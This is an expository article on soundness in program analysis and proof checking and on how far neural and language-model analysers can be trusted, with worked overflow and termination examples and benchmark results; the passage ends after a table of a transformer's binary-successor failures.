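# Trusting learned components in formal verification and proof tools

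## Program analysis, proof checking and what it means to be sound

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as it should. Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, describes it as proving that the semantics of a program (what its executions actually do) satisfies its specification (what they are supposed to do). A specification plays the same role as the statement of a theorem in mathematics, and it has to be precise enough to prove something about. Two examples are "the program never divides by zero" and "the output list holds the same items as the input list, in ascending order".

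Two kinds of software help with such proofs. A static analyser examines the text of a program, without running it, to work out what holds in every possible run. Optimising compilers have used static analysis since the early 1960s (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025, *Static Program Analysis*), and other tools use it to look for null pointers, array accesses out of bounds and divisions by zero. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks proofs that people write in it.

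Program analysers and proof checkers can both contain a learned component, which is a part trained on data, such as a neural network. A conventional analyser can come with a proof that every program it reports as safe is safe, whereas a network trained to give the same answers usually comes with a measure of its accuracy on test programs. This difference matters most where wrongly reporting a program as safe would have serious consequences.

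### Computing with approximate values

A program that reads an integer has as many possible runs as there are integers, so an analyser can't go through them one at a time. Instead, it replaces the actual values with a smaller set of approximate ones and computes with those. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s, is the theory of how to do this safely. *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) describes it as a general method for proving systems correct "by sound (and sometimes complete) approximation" of their semantics.

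The first example in Møller and Schwartzbach's notes is an analysis that tracks only signs. A variable can be positive, negative, zero or "don't know", and a fifth value covers expressions that never evaluate to a number, for instance because no run reaches them. Suppose a program sets a to 42 and b to 87 and then, depending on the input, sets c to either a + b or a − b. The sum of two positive numbers is positive, but their difference could have any sign, so the only safe value for c after the branches join is "don't know".

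Interval analysis is more precise because it keeps a lower and an upper bound for each variable. For example, adding a number between 1 and 10 to a number between −5 and 7 gives a number between −4 and 17.

In a loop, the values at the top depend on the values at the bottom, so the analyser goes through the loop repeatedly, merging each new result with the previous one, until it reaches a fixed point, where another pass changes nothing. With signs, this process always stops, because an entry can only become less precise and there are few steps up to "don't know". With intervals, it may never stop. For example, if y starts at 0 and the loop adds 1 on each pass, the analyser computes [0, 1], then [0, 2], then [0, 3], and so on.

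The usual remedy, widening, rounds the bounds outwards to the nearest of a few chosen numbers, typically the constants in the program and ±∞. In Møller and Schwartzbach's example the constants are 0, 1 and 7, and the interval for y goes from [0, 1] to [0, 7] to [0, ∞] and stays there. Widening loses precision. In the same program, x always equals 8 when the loop ends, but widening gives it the interval [7, ∞]. A few further rounds without widening narrow this to [8, 8].

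The guarantee comes from a condition on the individual rules. Let F be the function that takes a set of program states and returns the starting states together with every state the program can reach from that set in one step. Let G be the analyser's approximate version of F, and let γ(a) be the set of actual states that an approximate value a represents. The condition is that F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(G(a)) for every a, which means that an approximate step must cover every actual step. Suppose this holds, and that a larger input to F or G never gives a smaller output. If the analyser reaches a fixed point a, where G(a) = a, then F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(a), so the program starts inside γ(a) and no step leads out of it. The reachable states form the smallest set with that property, so they all lie inside γ(a). This remains true with widening, which only makes the set larger. If no state in γ(a) divides by zero, no run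 of the program does, whatever the input and however often the loop repeats.

### Why every automatic analysis fails somewhere

The drawback of this guarantee is that γ(a) usually contains states the program never reaches, and some of those may look dangerous. Better rules can exclude more of these states, but no rules can exclude all of them for every program. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no nontrivial class of recursively enumerable sets is "completely recursive". For programs, this means that no algorithm can take any program and decide whether what the program computes has a given property, unless that property holds for all programs or for none.

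No analyser can always tell whether a program ever divides by zero. Suppose one could. For any program p, we could build a new program that first simulates p and then divides 5 by 0. The new program divides by zero exactly if p halts, so the analyser would determine whether p halts, which Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do for every p. Møller and Schwartzbach use the same argument for the question of whether a variable is constant. They also prove by diagonalisation that the task remains impossible even if the analyser only has to handle programs that always halt.

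Every automatic tool must therefore fail on some programs, but its designers can choose how. Cousot lists three options: the tool may run forever, be unsound, or be incomplete. An analysis is sound if every program it reports as safe is safe, and complete if it reports every safe program as safe. A sound analysis has no missed errors (unsafe programs reported as safe), and a complete one has no false alarms (warnings about safe programs).

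Either property is easy to achieve on its own. An analyser that answers "don't know" to everything is sound but useless, and answering "safe" to everything makes it complete but dangerous. It is harder to stay sound while answering "safe" as often as possible, though this can be done well for particular families of programs and properties. Cousot mentions analysers in industrial use with very few false alarms or none. But many analysers for everyday languages give up some soundness on purpose, to run faster or to produce fewer warnings. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that people who build automated testing tools use "sound" differently, to mean that every error a tool reports is genuine, even though it may miss others.

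Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle searching them all would answer any question about its behavior. In practice, there are usually too many states to search.

### A division that is safe only over the integers

A program reads a whole number x, computes d = x\*x + 7 and divides 100 by d. Its specification is that d is never zero. This holds over the ordinary integers, because a square is never negative and so d is at least 7.

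Processor arithmetic differs from ordinary integer arithmetic because a processor stores each number in a fixed number of bits, k, and keeps only the remainder on division by 2^k. *Unrestricted Termination and Non-Termination Arguments for Bit-Vector Programs* (2014) illustrates the problem with x + 1 > x, which is true for all integers but fails on a machine when x is 2^k − 1, because adding 1 gives 0. The C standard requires this wrap-around for unsigned numbers and leaves signed overflow undefined.

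Let x and d be unsigned 8-bit integers, which range from 0 to 255. For x = 53, the sum is 53² + 7 = 2,816, which is 11 × 256, so d is stored as 0 and the division fails. The only other values of x for which it fails are 75, 181 and 203.

Using wider integers does not prevent this failure. With k-bit integers, the program fails when x² + 7 is a multiple of 2^k. Because −7 leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, it has exactly four square roots modulo 2^k for every k ≥ 3. A root r for k bits gives a root for k + 1 bits. If r² + 7 is also a multiple of 2^(k+1), r still works. Otherwise, r² + 7 leaves remainder 2^k on division by 2^(k+1), and r + 2^(k−1) works because r is odd. The other three roots modulo 2^k are −r, r + 2^(k−1) and −r + 2^(k−1). For 8 bits and r = 53, these are 203, 181 and 75. For 32 bits, the failing inputs are 479,772,853, 1,667,710,795, 2,627,256,501 and 3,815,194,443.

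Random testing will almost certainly miss them. A million random 32-bit inputs include at least one of the four with probability 1 − (1 − 4/2^32)^1,000,000, or about 0.09%. Trying all 4.3 billion inputs is feasible for a single 32-bit variable, but with 64 bits there are still only four failures among 1.8 × 10^19 inputs. Møller and Schwartzbach give an even harder example, a two-line program whose behavior depends on whether the cubes of three integers can add up to 42. That question was open from 1954 until 2019, when a search that took over a million hours of computing found an answer.

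An interval analysis that allows for wrap-around does raise an alarm. *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* (2024) describes one way to build such an analysis, which is to arrange the numbers of a type in a ring so that an interval can run past the largest number and continue from the smallest. For 8-bit numbers, the interval ⟨253, 2⟩ stands for 253, 254, 255, 0, 1 and 2. In the example, x may be anything from 0 to 255. The textbook rule for multiplication treats the two factors of x\*x as unrelated, so it allows any 8-bit number as their product. After adding 7, the interval still contains every 8-bit number, including zero, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. *Formal Verification of a C Value Analysis Based on Abstract Interpretation* (2013) presents a coarser method that gives the same outcome by falling back to "any value" wherever the analyser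 cannot rule out an overflow.

The alarm is correct, though the analyser has not found 53 or any other failing input. If x\*x + 3 replaces x\*x + 7, the analyser computes the same intervals and gives the same warning, but the alarm is false. Squares leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 on division by 8, so x\*x + 3 leaves 3, 4 or 7 and cannot wrap round to zero. An analysis that kept the set of possible remainders on division by 8 could tell the two programs apart, but it would need more bookkeeping.

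An interval analysis that ignores wrap-around would put x\*x between 0 and 65,025 and d between 7 and 65,032 in the 8-bit program. Since the range for d excludes zero, it would report "safe". The arithmetic is correct, and the answer would be sound if the program computed with unlimited integers, but the analysis has missed an error in the program that actually runs. A programmer who reasons that a square plus seven must be positive makes the same mistake. A few hundred random tests would very probably expose the error with 8-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, a million random tests would very probably all pass, making the wrong "safe" look plausible. The 32-bit division fails for only four of 4,294,967,296 inputs, so failure is very unlikely if x is random, but an attacker who can choose x can cause it deliberately.

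*Automatic Repair of Overflowing Expressions with Abstract Interpretation* (2013) proposes that analysers suggest fixes, such as doing the calculation in a wider type, as well as giving warnings. If x has 32 bits and the program computes d in 64, the largest possible d is (2^32 − 1)² + 7 = 2^64 − 2^33 + 8, which fits without wrapping. The interval for d then starts at 7, and the analyser that warned before the repair can now soundly report "safe".

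### Proof assistants and their kernels

In a proof assistant, the user states a claim in a formal language, for example that x\*x + 7 ≠ 0 for every natural number x, and then has to prove it. The user can write the proof step by step or use automated procedures, called tactics, to search for the steps. Both methods produce a complete formal proof, which a small part of the software, the kernel, checks against the fixed rules of the logic and accepts or rejects. Tactics can be large, experimental and full of bugs without endangering the result, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce. The kernel can also have bugs, which is one reason designers try to keep it small.

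The claim about natural numbers has a very short proof. The corresponding claim about 32-bit numbers is false (x = 479,772,853 is a counterexample), so a sound kernel will reject every attempted proof of it. The user is responsible for choosing which of the two claims to state.

Rice's theorem does not limit the kernel, because checking a proof is easier than analysing a program. An analyser must determine from the program alone whether it is safe. The kernel is given a finished proof along with the claim, and can decide whether the proof is valid by checking each step. The hard part is finding the proof, which is left to a person or another program.

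### Answering and proposing

A learned component can either give the verdict that people act on or propose a candidate that another program must check.

Cummins, Leather and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Data Flow Analysis*, trained a neural network for the first job. They ran five conventional compiler analyses on a large collection of programs and trained the network to predict the results. No later step checks the network's predictions for new programs. An unchecked network that had learned the rule "a square plus a positive number is never zero" would pass nearly every test but would still classify the 32-bit division as safe.

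In the second job, the network might suggest a proof, which a kernel then accepts or rejects. A bad suggestion wastes some time. A certificate is any evidence that a separate program can check in this way, and a proof is one kind of certificate.

Tools built on large language models are not always easy to classify. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes LuaTaint, an analyser for the web interfaces of networked devices that uses GPT-4 to prune false alarms. Deleting an alarm amounts to judging the flagged code safe. If the model deletes the warning about 100/(x\*x + 7) on the ground that squares are never negative, the combined tool misses the error, even if the underlying analyser is sound.

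In IRIS, another system in the survey, the model's role is closer to proposing. IRIS traces whether data from untrusted sources can reach dangerous operations. Conventional analysis collects the candidate sources and operations, and a language model selects those that matter for a given type of vulnerability. A rule-based analyser then uses the model's list to trace the data. Unlike a proof checker, which checks the proof it is given, the analyser does not test whether the list is complete. If the model leaves out a dangerous operation, the analyser does not look for flows into it and misses any vulnerability there, even when all its rules work correctly.

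## Networks that imitate a program analysis

A network imitates a program analysis when it gives the same kind of answer as an analyser without applying the analyser's rules. Developers can train a network on an analyser's answers for many programs, or they can ask a general language model the question the analyser would answer. Either way, the answers come without a soundness proof, so users must judge from the network's results on test programs how far to trust it on a new one.

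### Learning data flow analysis from examples

Cummins and colleagues trained a network on the results of five compiler analyses. The network copies the structure of those analyses as well as their answers. A conventional data flow analysis attaches facts to each point in a program, such as which variables the program may read later. A transfer function describes how an instruction changes the facts, a meet operator merges the facts where two paths join, and the analyser repeats both until it reaches a fixed point.

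The learned version represents a program as a graph with a vertex for every instruction, variable and constant, and with edges for control flow, data flow and function calls. Each vertex holds a list of numbers. In each round, every vertex sends its neighbours messages computed by a learned formula from the sender's numbers, the type of edge and the position of the operand (so that a/b differs from b/a). Each vertex averages the messages it receives, and another learned formula updates its numbers. The messages take the place of transfer functions, and the averaging and updating take the place of the meet operator. After 30 rounds, a final layer turns each vertex's numbers into a yes or a no.

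*PROGRAML* (Cummins, Fisches and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of the design, explains why it suits a question such as which instructions can run after a given one. The network only has to learn to pass a mark along control-flow edges and ignore the other edges. A network that reads the program as a long sequence would have to keep track of every open branch while skipping unrelated code.

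The conventional analyses produced 15.4 million examples from 461,000 files of compiler code. Each example marks one vertex as a starting point and labels every vertex yes or no. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the network's "yes" labels that are right) with recall (the share of the true "yes" labels that it finds).

| Analysis | What it finds | Graphs needing up to 30 steps | Up to 60 steps | All graphs |
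|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Instructions that can run after the marked one | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.943 |
| Dominance | Instructions that no run reaches without passing the marked one | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.123 |
| Data dependencies | Instructions whose results the marked one needs | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.965 |
| Liveness | Variables that the program may still read after the marked instruction | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.625 |
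| Common subexpressions | Other instructions that compute the same expression | 0.996 | 0.967 | 0.959 |

The paper's headline result is an F1 of at least 0.939 on all five tasks "within a bounded problem size", though its table gives 0.937 for liveness. The bound limits the result to graphs that the conventional analysis finishes in at most 30 steps, which excludes 28.7% of them. When Cummins and colleagues doubled the number of rounds without retraining, the networks did almost as well on graphs needing up to 60 steps, so the networks had learned something close to a repeatable step.

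On the full collection, the networks did badly on two of the tasks. They ran for 200 rounds, which is too few for the 9.6% of graphs that need more (one needs 28,727) and far too many for most of the others. Some networks became unstable when they ran for too long. The dominance network gave so many "yes" labels that about 14 in 15 of them were wrong. A conventional analyser avoids running for too few or too many rounds because it stops at the fixed point.

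F1 also does not show which way the errors go, so a network with harmless errors can have the same score as one with dangerous errors. A compiler can use liveness to decide when to reuse a register. If the analysis wrongly lists a variable as live, the compiler wastes a register, but if it misses a live variable, the compiler may overwrite a value that the program still needs. Even on the smaller graphs, liveness recall was 0.916, so the network missed about 8% of the live variables. For dominance, the dangerous mistake is a wrong "yes", because the compiler may then move code to a place where it does not always run before its result is needed.

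These analyses tested what networks can learn. Compilers did not need a replacement, because conventional methods already solve all five tasks perfectly.

### From single facts to whole programs

A score of 0.998 is computed over individual vertices, but a safety check depends on the whole answer for a program. The average graph in the collection has 581 vertices. If a network labels each vertex correctly with probability 99.9% and its errors are independent, it labels an entire graph of that size correctly with probability 0.999^581, or about 56%.

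Errors within one program are probably not independent, because a wrong label can spread to its neighbours. Without independence, we can conclude only that an error rate of 0.1% per vertex leaves between 42% and 99.9% of such graphs entirely correct. Graphs have 0.581 errors on average, so the share is 42% if no graph contains more than one error, and it rises to 99.9% if all the errors fall in one graph out of every thousand.

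Su and McMillan (2025), in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, asked language models to produce call graphs, which record which functions call which others. After they trained CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, on this task, 94% of the calls it listed for Java programs were correct, but only 22% of its call graphs were entirely correct. Without such training, GPT-4o mini got about 12% of the calls right and Gemini about 19%, and asking them to think step by step did not help. Su and McMillan did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their reference answers came from conventional tools, so models were scored on agreement with those tools, even where the tools were wrong.

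Reasoning models do better but are still less accurate when they must give a complete answer. *CORE* (Xie, Zheng et al., 2025) tested ten models on functions of 21 to 100 lines. When asked whether one part of a function depends on another, OpenAI's o3 reached an F1 of 92.6%. When asked to list everything that a given part depends on, it gave exactly the right list 42.6% of the time. For information flow, which includes indirect influence through conditions, the share of exactly right lists fell to 15.6%. Models newer than these 2025 ones would probably score higher on both kinds of question.

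A missing fact matters even more when a conventional analyser builds on it. *POLYFLOW* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) analyses software that mixes C with Python or Java. Its analyser uses several language models to fill in connections that it cannot work out itself, for example where a program chooses at run time which function to call. It adds the connections to its graph and repeats until it reaches a fixed point. The result is still not sound, because the models may leave out a possible behaviour. On a benchmark with known answers, the system had 97.9% precision and 87.3% recall, so it missed about one flow in eight. It is still useful for finding bugs, and found 17 previously unreported exploitable vulnerabilities in real software.

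### Language models and the halting problem

The most direct comparison with conventional verifiers is on termination, which Turing proved undecidable. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. About 66% of the programs halt on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one. A model could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown".

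With "does not terminate", the model also had to supply a witness, a small graph describing how the program enters a loop and keeps returning to the same point. UAutomizer, a conventional verifier, checked whether the program could really follow that path. The scoring came from the competition:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", valid witness | +1 |
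| Correct "does not terminate", no valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

Each model answered 20 times per program. For the single-answer score, Sultan and colleagues picked one of the 20 at random. For the voting score, they picked ten and kept the verdict only if all the votes other than "unknown" agreed. Otherwise, the result was "unknown". They repeated the sampling 100 times and averaged the totals, which give equal weight to four categories of program.

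| Model or tool | Single answer | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM (Meta) | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |
| PROTON (conventional) | 3,685 | – |
| UAutomizer (conventional) | 3,334 | – |
| AProVE (conventional) | 2,219 | – |
| Highest possible score | 4,079 | – |

With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trailed only PROTON, the category winner. Neither model had special training or prompting for the task, and both have since been succeeded by newer models. The comparison is inexact because the models did not run under competition conditions and voting requires many answers per program. However, the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, while the study used only one validator, which may have lowered the models' scores.

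PROTON does not prove all of its own "terminates" answers either. According to Sultan and colleagues, it detects non-termination soundly but falls back on "high-confidence" checks for termination. A high score in this competition is therefore no evidence that a tool is sound, even if the tool is conventional.

The models were much better at giving the right verdict than at supporting it. GPT-5 gave a valid witness for 41.4% of its correct "does not terminate" answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 40.7%. Most of the rejected witnesses had the right format but described a run that the validator could not confirm. The study required no evidence for "terminates" answers, which are the ones that would let a program through a safety check.

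Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of evidence, a formula for the inputs on which the program runs forever, such as "x < −1 and y > 0". On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right formula 87% of the time and a valid witness graph 80% of the time. On another 40, whose conditions involved products and squares, its formula was exactly right 77% of the time. Some of the wrong formulas covered only part of the inputs on which the program runs forever, which would still be enough to show that it can.

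All the models scored lower on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 correctly called terminating averaged about 4,400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while those it wrongly called terminating averaged about 13,500. It failed on 15% of multi-threaded programs, which run several sequences of instructions at once, but on almost none of the programs built around simple loops and arrays. Since the benchmark is public, the models may have seen some of the programs in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorization is unlikely to explain the results, partly because renaming variables and functions made no difference on a related benchmark.

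### The break-even error rate

In the competition, a correct "terminates" answer scores 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so sixteen correct answers make up for one wrong one. If a "terminates" answer is wrong with probability p, its expected score is 2(1 − p) − 32p, or 2 − 34p. This is better than the zero points for "unknown" only if p is below 1/17, or about 5.9%.

More generally, suppose a correct "safe" is worth b, a wrong "safe" costs c and declining to answer is worth nothing. Answering "safe" is then worthwhile if

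p < b / (b + c).

If declining carries a penalty r, such as the time an engineer spends reviewing the program, the limit rises to (b + r) / (b + c). A larger r justifies more risk, though only a little more when c is very large.

The "does not terminate" answers score 1 or −16, so they have the same limit of 1 in 17 if every witness is valid. If only 41% of the witnesses are valid, the limit falls to 0.41/16.41, or about 1 in 40.

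A rough calculation suggests that GPT-5 easily met the limit for "terminates". It produced valid witnesses for 40.7% of all non-terminating programs and 41.4% of those it recognized as non-terminating, so it must have recognized about 98.3% of the total (40.7/41.4). It can therefore have wrongly answered "terminates" for at most 1.7% of the roughly 800 non-terminating programs, or about 14. It gave around 1,500 correct "terminates" answers, so fewer than 1% of its "terminates" answers were wrong.

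This is good enough when a wrong answer does 16 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If it did 1,000 times as much harm, the highest acceptable error rate would be 1 in 1,001, and the same results could not show that GPT-5 met that limit. The ratio could be far higher for a flaw in a medical device or an aircraft.

### Answering only when confident

A tool can reduce its errors by answering fewer questions. In the halting study, voting did this by changing only 3% of GPT-5's verdicts and 8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's to "unknown". The weaker models gave inconsistent answers more often, and voting improved their scores more. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 225 points to 2,895, but it gave no answer on 23% of the programs.

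Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, ten attempts would all be wrong on about one program in 10^13. But the ten attempts come from the same trained model, so a misunderstanding that affects one can affect them all. Unanimous agreement therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the error rate.

Extra information can also make a model answer when it should not. In *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026), a language model judged 32 Java programs from SV-COMP. On its own, it averaged 12.7 correct verdicts, 1 incorrect verdict and 18.3 unresolved cases. When it also received the raw output of JBMC, a conventional verifier, it gave 22 correct verdicts but 7 incorrect ones. On the halting study's scale, the extra correct verdicts would add at most 19 points and the extra incorrect ones would subtract at least 96.

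A fixed rule that combined JBMC's output with a replay of its counterexamples on a real Java system did better than both, with 26 correct verdicts, 6 unresolved cases and no errors. The comparison was uneven because the model had not seen the replay results. Still, the rule left a case unresolved when there wasn't enough evidence, while the model often guessed.

Conformal prediction is a way to abstain that comes with a guarantee. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for programs that send data to a language model. An analyser that tracks sensitive or untrusted data needs to know which inputs influenced the model's output. Assuming that they all did is safe but causes many false alarms. Sightline scores each input by how strongly each part of the model attends to it, and drops the inputs with low scores. A missed error here is a dropped input that did influence the output.

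The method sets the cut-off using inputs that are known to have influenced an output. Suppose we have the scores of 999 such inputs and will accept a 1% chance of missing the next one. We put the cut-off at the tenth-lowest score, so we miss the next influential input only if its score is among the ten lowest of the 1,000. The chance of that is 10 in 1,000 if the input is exchangeable with the other 999, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. With n scores and an accepted miss rate α, the cut-off is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. For α = 1% and fewer than 99 scores, k is 0 and the tool must keep every input.

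This argument does not depend on how good the scores are. Random scores would satisfy the guarantee, but they would remove only about 1% of the false alarms. Sightline removed between 44% and 66% of them, depending on the model, while missing about 1% of the true influences. Xu and colleagues proved the guarantee in Lean, so there is little reason to doubt the mathematics, but the assumption that new inputs are exchangeable with the old ones may fail.

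Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. In one test, Xu and colleagues calibrated several methods to miss 5% of true influences overall. In the 20% of cases where the language model was most confident in its output, one older method missed 27.4% and Sightline missed 10.1%. Calibrating each of the five confidence groups separately brought the miss rate below the chosen level in every group, but caused a few more false alarms. This approach requires groups that are defined in advance and have enough data, and it cannot guarantee anything about a single program.

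New programs may also differ from the calibration data. Sightline's miss rate stayed at about 1% when the calibration data came from a different collection of programs, but some of the other methods missed more. An attacker who searches for inputs with misleadingly low scores would break the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration data. Three language models decided by majority vote which inputs had really influenced an output. The 1% miss rate is measured against those labels, which can be wrong.

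### Is an accurate network good enough for a safety check?

The case for relying on a network that imitates a program analysis has three premises: the network is right about nearly all the test programs, the programs it will analyze in use resemble the test programs, and its remaining errors are rare enough to accept.

The best models of 2026 make the first premise plausible, but overall accuracy can hide different kinds of error. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether each of 500 C programs satisfied a given property. Half of the programs violated it. Claude Opus 4.7 was right about 98.3% of the programs that satisfied the property and 92% of those that violated it. Four models caught fewer than half the violations, although all 14 were right about more than 84% of the programs that satisfied the property.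 The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, so the results probably understate what they can do.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a language model that rejected 56 of 103 correct programs but accepted only 2 of 103 incorrect ones. Its overall accuracy was only 72%, but it accepted far fewer incorrect programs than a typical model in the tests by Bayer and colleagues. For a safety check, the share of incorrect programs accepted matters more than overall accuracy.

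The second premise is weaker, partly because it depends on the proportion of unsafe programs. Suppose every mistake Claude Opus 4.7 made on an unsafe program was to call it safe. When half of the programs are unsafe, 7.5% of its "safe" answers are wrong, which is above the competition's limit of 1 in 17. When a fifth are unsafe, as in the collection the test programs came from, only 2% are wrong. The same miss rate can therefore be acceptable for code from careful programmers but not for code from strangers.

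Program length also affects how many violations a network catches. Claude Opus 4.7 caught only 77.7% of the violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines, and much real software is longer. A network may also have learned a shortcut that works on the test programs but fails on others.

The errors also tend to involve unusual inputs. Bayer and colleagues had a language model classify the 1,069 violations that the 14 tested models missed. By its classification, the tested model overlooked the special case that triggers the failure in 44% of the misses, and identified the bug but argued that it was harmless in another 27%. One of the test programs subtracts 2 from an unsigned number until it reaches 0. If the number is odd, it goes from 1 to the largest unsigned value, which is also odd, and the loop never ends. Mistral Large 3 identified the wraparound but concluded that the number must eventually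 reach 0. A conventional analysis that models machine arithmetic correctly can't make this mistake, however rarely odd numbers occur.

On the third premise, testing can show that errors are uncommon but cannot easily show that they are extremely rare. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 found all 897 memory errors in one set of C programs and wrongly flagged 153 of 814 safe ones. At the 95% confidence level, no misses in 897 independent trials is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 1 in 300. The programs came from Juliet, a public test suite in which many programs are variations on the same flaw, so the trials were not really independent and the miss rate on other code could be higher.

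To show that a model misses fewer than one in a million unsafe programs, testers would have to run it on about three million independent unsafe programs, representative of the code that the tool will analyse, without a single miss. They would have to repeat these tests for each new version of the model. A soundness proof for a conventional analyser, by contrast, covers every program.

None of this matters much when a wrong answer does little harm. Cummins and colleagues also used their graph network to predict whether a program would run faster on a computer's main processor or its graphics processor. On one of two hardware combinations, it chose wrongly 13.4% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the best earlier method. The program computes the same result on either processor, so a wrong choice only makes it run slower, and the break-even error rate is high.

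## Reading out the learned algorithm and predicting where it fails

Testing measures how often a network fails, but it doesn't show which untested inputs it will fail on. Another approach is to work out the procedure the trained network follows, then look for inputs on which that procedure goes wrong. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues tried this in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023), using small networks trained to imitate simple recursive functions. For one function, they reported predicting 91% of the network's failures. In a longer paper, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), the same group tried to repair the failures.

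### Structural recursion and the binary successor

A recursive function calls itself, and in structural recursion each call works on a smaller part of the same data, such as the rest of a list or one branch of a tree, so the calls must end. Proof assistants depend on this pattern. Rocq (formerly Coq) accepts only recursive functions that terminate, and a proof by induction has the same shape as a structurally recursive function, with a base case and a step from smaller pieces to larger ones.

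The main test function is binary successor, which adds one to a binary number. Proof tools need to move between two ways of writing numbers. In unary form, 3 is "the successor of the successor of 1", which is easy to reason about but very long for large numbers. Binary is compact but harder to reason about. According to Zhang and colleagues, there is no general way to carry functions and proofs from one form to the other without discovering something that behaves like binary successor. Researchers in proof automation have used this problem as a benchmark for over two decades.

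The function has three cases:

- The successor of 1 is 10.
- If a number ends in 0, change that 0 to 1.
- If a longer number ends in 1, change that 1 to 0 and apply the function to the digits before it.

For 1011 (eleven), the last digit becomes 0 and the function moves on to 101. The last digit of 101 also becomes 0, which leaves 10, and 10 becomes 11. The result is 1100 (twelve). The more 1s a number ends in, the deeper the recursion goes.

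Six examples are enough to show all three cases, and a person could guess the rule from them. The networks had up to 131,072 examples, which paired the numbers from 1 upwards with their successors. Half of these numbers end in 0 and need no recursion, a quarter end in 01 and need one recursive call, and very few need ten or more.

The networks were tiny transformers, the design behind today's language models. A two-layer encoder reads the input, and a two-layer decoder writes the answer one digit at a time, using the encoder's results and the digits already written. Each digit carries a position code, a list of numbers that marks its place in the sequence, and the leading 1 has its own symbol. During training, the researchers put random amounts of padding in front of the numbers so that the network could later handle longer ones. They trained separate networks on numbers in natural order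 and in reverse order, with the last digit first.

### From attention maps to an algorithm

A transformer's attention heads control how much each position draws on information from the others. Zhang and colleagues plotted these weights and found a head in the last decoder layer, which they called a recursion head, that behaved differently in the recursive part of the answer. In natural order, it pointed to the digit just before the final run of 0s and kept pointing there until the end. In reversed order, it pointed to the 1s the decoder had already written.

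Such a map shows only a correlation, because the output may not depend on what the head points to. To find out what the output did depend on, the researchers inserted, removed or flipped digits in the decoder's unfinished answer, or swapped position codes, and observed what the decoder wrote next.

In natural order, changing the digits made little difference, as the network could still write the rest of the answer correctly. Changing the position codes had a large effect. When the researchers moved the code for the start of the recursive part to a random place, the network wrote a 1 followed by 0s from there. When they moved the code for the end of the answer, the network stopped early. This suggested the following algorithm:

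1. Use the input to find the last 0 and the place where the answer should end.
2. Copy all the digits before the last 0.
3. Write a 1, and then write 0s until the end.

With the digits in reversed order, the extracted algorithm writes 0s until it reaches the first 0 of the input, writes a 1 there, and copies the remaining digits. Whether the network copied seemed to depend on whether it had already written a 1. For example, 10111 (twenty-three) is 11101 in reversed order, and the correct answer is 00011. If someone changes the first 0 of the answer to a 1 while the network is writing, a network following this algorithm would start copying too early and produce 11101. In tests of this kind, the network copied the rest of the input perfectly in about 93.15% of cases. In the others, it began writing 1s but went wrong after a few digits.

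The 93.15% measures how well the algorithm predicts the network's behavior when someone disturbs the network. It doesn't measure the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs or the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. The test is still much stronger evidence than the attention map, because changing the supposed cause usually produced the predicted effect.

Neither algorithm is recursive, since each finds the right place and then writes the answer in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of recursion inside the networks by training a simple classifier to predict, from the average of the encoder's outputs, whether an input needed recursion. At the higher of two learning rates, it was right on 66% of test inputs in natural order and 56% in reversed order. This is weak evidence, because averaging over all positions may erase the information the classifier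 needs.

### Working the failure by hand

The natural-order shortcut is correct for every number that contains a 0. For 1011, it copies the leading 1, replaces the 0 with a 1, and finishes with two 0s, giving 1100. For 1010, the last 0 is the last digit, so it copies 101 and writes a 1, giving 1011.

The number 111 (seven) has no 0 to change. Its successor is 1000, and the shortcut has no step for adding the extra digit. The place "just before the final run of 1s" now lies in the padding in front of the number. Zhang and colleagues observed that the network still started there, writing the symbol for a leading 1 and then 0s, but stopped one digit too soon.

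| Input | Correct successor | Answer from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 (10) | 1011 (11) | 1011 (11) |
| 1011 (11) | 1100 (12) | 1100 (12) |
| 111 (7) | 1000 (8) | 100 (4) |
| 1111 (15) | 10000 (16) | 1000 (8) |

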